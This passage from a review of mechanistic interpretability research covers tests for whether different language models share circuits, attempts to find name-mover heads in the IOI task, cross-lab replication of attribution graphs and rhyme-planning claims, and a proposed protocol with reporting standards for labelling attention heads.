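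The zero for the elimination account is limited evidence against it, because the account leaves several details open, such as how the neurons' contributions combine, and this weakens any compact proof based on it. Wu and colleagues, who wrote the proofs for both their own account and their rivals', concede that a failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation. They did establish that their own account nearly guarantees the accuracy of about half the networks. The earlier descriptions of single neurons were accurate but didn't explain how the neurons work together.

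### Comparing two models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same algorithm without anyone having to say what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they sample some:

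1. Make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how the model does the task.
2. Measure the distance between two networks by how badly a linear map turns the activations of one into those of the other, in both directions.
3. Check whether a variant of model 1 is closer to another variant of model 1 than to a variant of model 2. Do the same starting from model 2.
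4. Repeat, and count how many of the two checks succeed per round.

If the models share an algorithm, each check should be like a coin toss, and on average one of the two should succeed. If the algorithms differ, both should nearly always succeed. The score, called congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |average successes per round − 1|

With ten rounds, 10 successes out of 20 would give a score of 1, and 19 out of 20 would give 0.1.

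Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on a task with known answers. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs for it. Four sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They compiled each program into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it with different weights and architectures, using the method behind InterpBench's semi-synthetic networks. Variants of the same program scored high. The sorting programs averaged 0.43 among themselves, while sorting and counting programs averaged 0.01 with each other. The score therefore also reflects partial similarity.

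Sun and Toneva then studied IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit and that the Pythia models share another. Congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Two cross-family pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, scored higher than the others, and Sun and Toneva can't explain why.

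The result matches the earlier circuit studies, but models in the same family also share training data and a tokenizer, which could make their activations similar even if they use different algorithms for IOI. A harder test would include two models from different families known to share an algorithm, or two from the same family known to use different ones. Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. For example, congruity between how GPT-2 names parts of speech and how it predicts ordinary text was 0.48, higher than the average among the sorting programs.

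Their theorems connect similarity of activations with sameness of interpretation, under four assumptions:

- A small change to a circuit causes only a proportionally small change in the activations.
- The two models' outputs never differ by more than a fixed amount on the task.
- A fixed set of observable components determines how far apart two implementations are.
- The activations contain enough information to recover those components, up to a small error.

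The test also needs a known circuit for each model to identify which components are safe to change. A high score can only suggest that a label already verified in one model, such as Pythia-160M, also applies to another, such as Pythia-2.8B.

### Looking for name movers in three larger models

Another way to carry a label over is to write it as a formula and apply it to every head in the new model. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) does this for name movers in three models that use about a billion parameters for each token. Each head's score is its attention to the correct name divided by its attention to the other name, counting only the mention of the other name that gets more attention. A head that gives 0.6 to "Mary" and 0.1 and 0.2 to the two mentions of "John" scores 3.

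He then mean-ablated the five highest-scoring heads in each model and compared the damage with that from ten random sets of heads in the same layers:

| Model | Accuracy before | Change, top five heads | Change, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | +7 points | +2.7 ± 4.0 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | −17 points | −9.6 ± 8.8 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | −18 points | −0.5 ± 5.1 |

Only OLMoE clearly depends on these heads. The highest-scoring head, L13H1, is in Pythia and gives the correct name about 20 times as much attention as the other name. Yet removing Pythia's top five heads made the model slightly more accurate. Xu classifies these five heads as correlates of the behaviour rather than causes.

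But another of his results suggests that the supposed name movers do contribute once the S-inhibition heads are gone. Ablating Pythia's S-inhibition heads alone caused a 33-point drop, while ablating both groups caused a 53-point drop and made the model rank the wrong name above the right one. Nobody has shown that these heads copy the name, either, because the formula covers only attention. The formula doesn't settle whether Pythia 1B has name movers, since the answer depends on which part of the label one requires.

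### Attribution graphs across laboratories

Some labels come from models whose weights aren't public, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis. In 2025, for example, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to describe several mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph shows which features influence which others on a single prompt, and how they lead to the answer. The features come from transcoders, which imitate the model's MLP layers.

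Anthropic then released software for making these graphs on open models. Participants in its fellows programme led the project with the interpretability group Decode Research. Two other research organisations, EleutherAI and Goodfire, wrote their own versions. In August 2025, researchers from these four organisations and Google DeepMind published a joint report on what they had been able to reproduce (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*).

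In that report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say the replications recovered many of the original findings. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the small open model Gemma-2 2B first activates "Texas" features and then features that promote "Austin". It also uses shortcuts that go straight from Dallas to Austin.

The new method gave a less tidy result on a familiar circuit. Hanna and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 small that complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" by promoting years after the first one and suppressing earlier years. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports features that also seem relevant, but several don't compare the two years. One promotes numbers above 60 whatever the first year was, so it would support 62 even if the first year ended in 90. Another is active only when the first year ends in a number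 from 6 to 14. A third responds to whether the number is odd or even.

Both studies used the same model weights, so the tool and the choice of prompts must account for much of the difference. Goodfire took its features from the graph for a single prompt and picked the clearest by hand. Lindsey and colleagues note a similar problem with addition. Other researchers had found that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs show many separate features for particular combinations of numbers, like entries in a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues warn that transcoders can break up a continuous structure this way and that a graph traces one calculation rather than the general algorithm.

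The hardest label to reproduce so far has been "planning". Anthropic had reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before it writes the line. Features for the rhyming word were active at the line break before the line began, and changing them there changed how the line ended. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He split the claim into three parts:

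| Claim | Result in the open models |
|---|---|
| The intervention works at only one position | Yes, in all seven combinations of model and transcoder |
| That position is the line break | No, it is at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word |
| The line break already holds the planned word | No sign of it |

Even the successful part is weak evidence for planning, because random features also had their greatest effect at the end of the prompt. When Jacopin intervened at the line break, the injected word usually became the first word of the new line without changing the rhyme. He also replaced everything the model stored at the line break with activations from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention.

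He doesn't regard this as a refutation, since his models are much smaller than Claude and he had to find features by a different method. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest that size matters. They define planning by two causal conditions: the model's representation of a future word must cause it to produce that word, and the representation must also shape the text before the word. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" should choose "an" rather than "a". In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability grew with size, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. With this definition, a second laboratory can report that a model meets one condition and fails the other, which is more informative than arguing over whether it "really" plans.

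### Standards for reporting

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the group multiplication dispute to argue for common auditing standards. Both original papers had passed peer review, and it took a third paper to show that their methods weren't comparable. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can attach replications, negative results and criticisms to a paper at any time, and where guidelines that prove useful gradually become standards. They also want a record of which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. They warn that a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

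More specific proposals mostly concern circuits. Under the grading scheme in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2*, researchers should report the ablation method, the effect size with a confidence interval, the same effect for random components, the full model's performance, and which further tests they have not done. The scheme places the IOI circuit in the second of five tiers, "causally suggestive".

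Mahale's rule is easier to adapt to labels. The analyst lists every setting a competent person could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the code that turns a result into a statement. The statement is acceptable only if a large enough share of the settings produce it. The lowest threshold he considers is 80%, and the most common IOI statement reached 41%. The rule doesn't require anyone to decide which setting is correct, but someone still has to decide which ones are defensible.

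### A protocol for "name mover"

Researchers can combine these pieces into a single test and set all of its details before anyone scores a head. The cutoffs below are invented, and a research group would have to justify its own.

The definition comes first. A head is a name mover if, at the last token of an IOI prompt:

- it gives the correct name at least twice as much attention as either mention of the other name;
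- its OV circuit copies at least 90% of names and at most 30% of other words;
- it adds more to the correct name's lead than any of ten random heads from the same layers, counting only what it writes directly to the output, so that backup heads can't hide the effect.

The inputs are 500 prompts in a published file. Half mention the repeated name first and half mention it second, because *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that L9H9 receives very different signals in the two cases. Every name is a single token in all the models under test, a precaution Xu also took. A quarter of the names are withheld until the cutoffs are final.

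The rival labels need prompts on which their predictions differ. Each cell shows whether a head with that label should copy the word:

| Words in the prompt | Name mover | Copies capitalised words | Copies any possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" and "John" | yes | yes | yes |
| "mary" and "john" | yes | no | yes |
| "Toyota" and "Honda" | no | yes | yes |
| Colours, in questions about objects | no | no | yes |

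The pass mark applies to the whole analysis as well as to each score. For example, two defensible lists of names, three sets of templates and two ways of choosing the random heads make 12 versions of the test. Under an 80% rule, a head keeps the label only if it passes at least ten of them.

A second team then works blind on 12 heads, three that passed the test and nine others from the same layers. An organiser gives the team access to the heads but hides their layer and head numbers. The model should be one with no published IOI analysis, because hiding the numbers wouldn't be enough for GPT-2 small, whose circuit people know and language models can recite. The team describes each head in its own words and predicts what the head will do on the sealed prompts before seeing the list of labels, which includes "none of these". If the team has to call exactly three heads name movers, a random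 guess has a 1 in 220 chance of picking the right three.

The predictions matter more than the choice from the list, because a program can score them. If the second team's description predicts a head's behavior better than "name mover" does, the first team should adopt it.

Finally, both teams write down what each outcome will mean in other models. A head that attends to the right name but adds nothing to the answer would count as a partial fit, and the teams would not loosen the definition to include it. L15H14 and L16H15 in GPT-2 medium, which copied names in one task and colours in another, should fail as name movers and fit the label "copies any possible answer".
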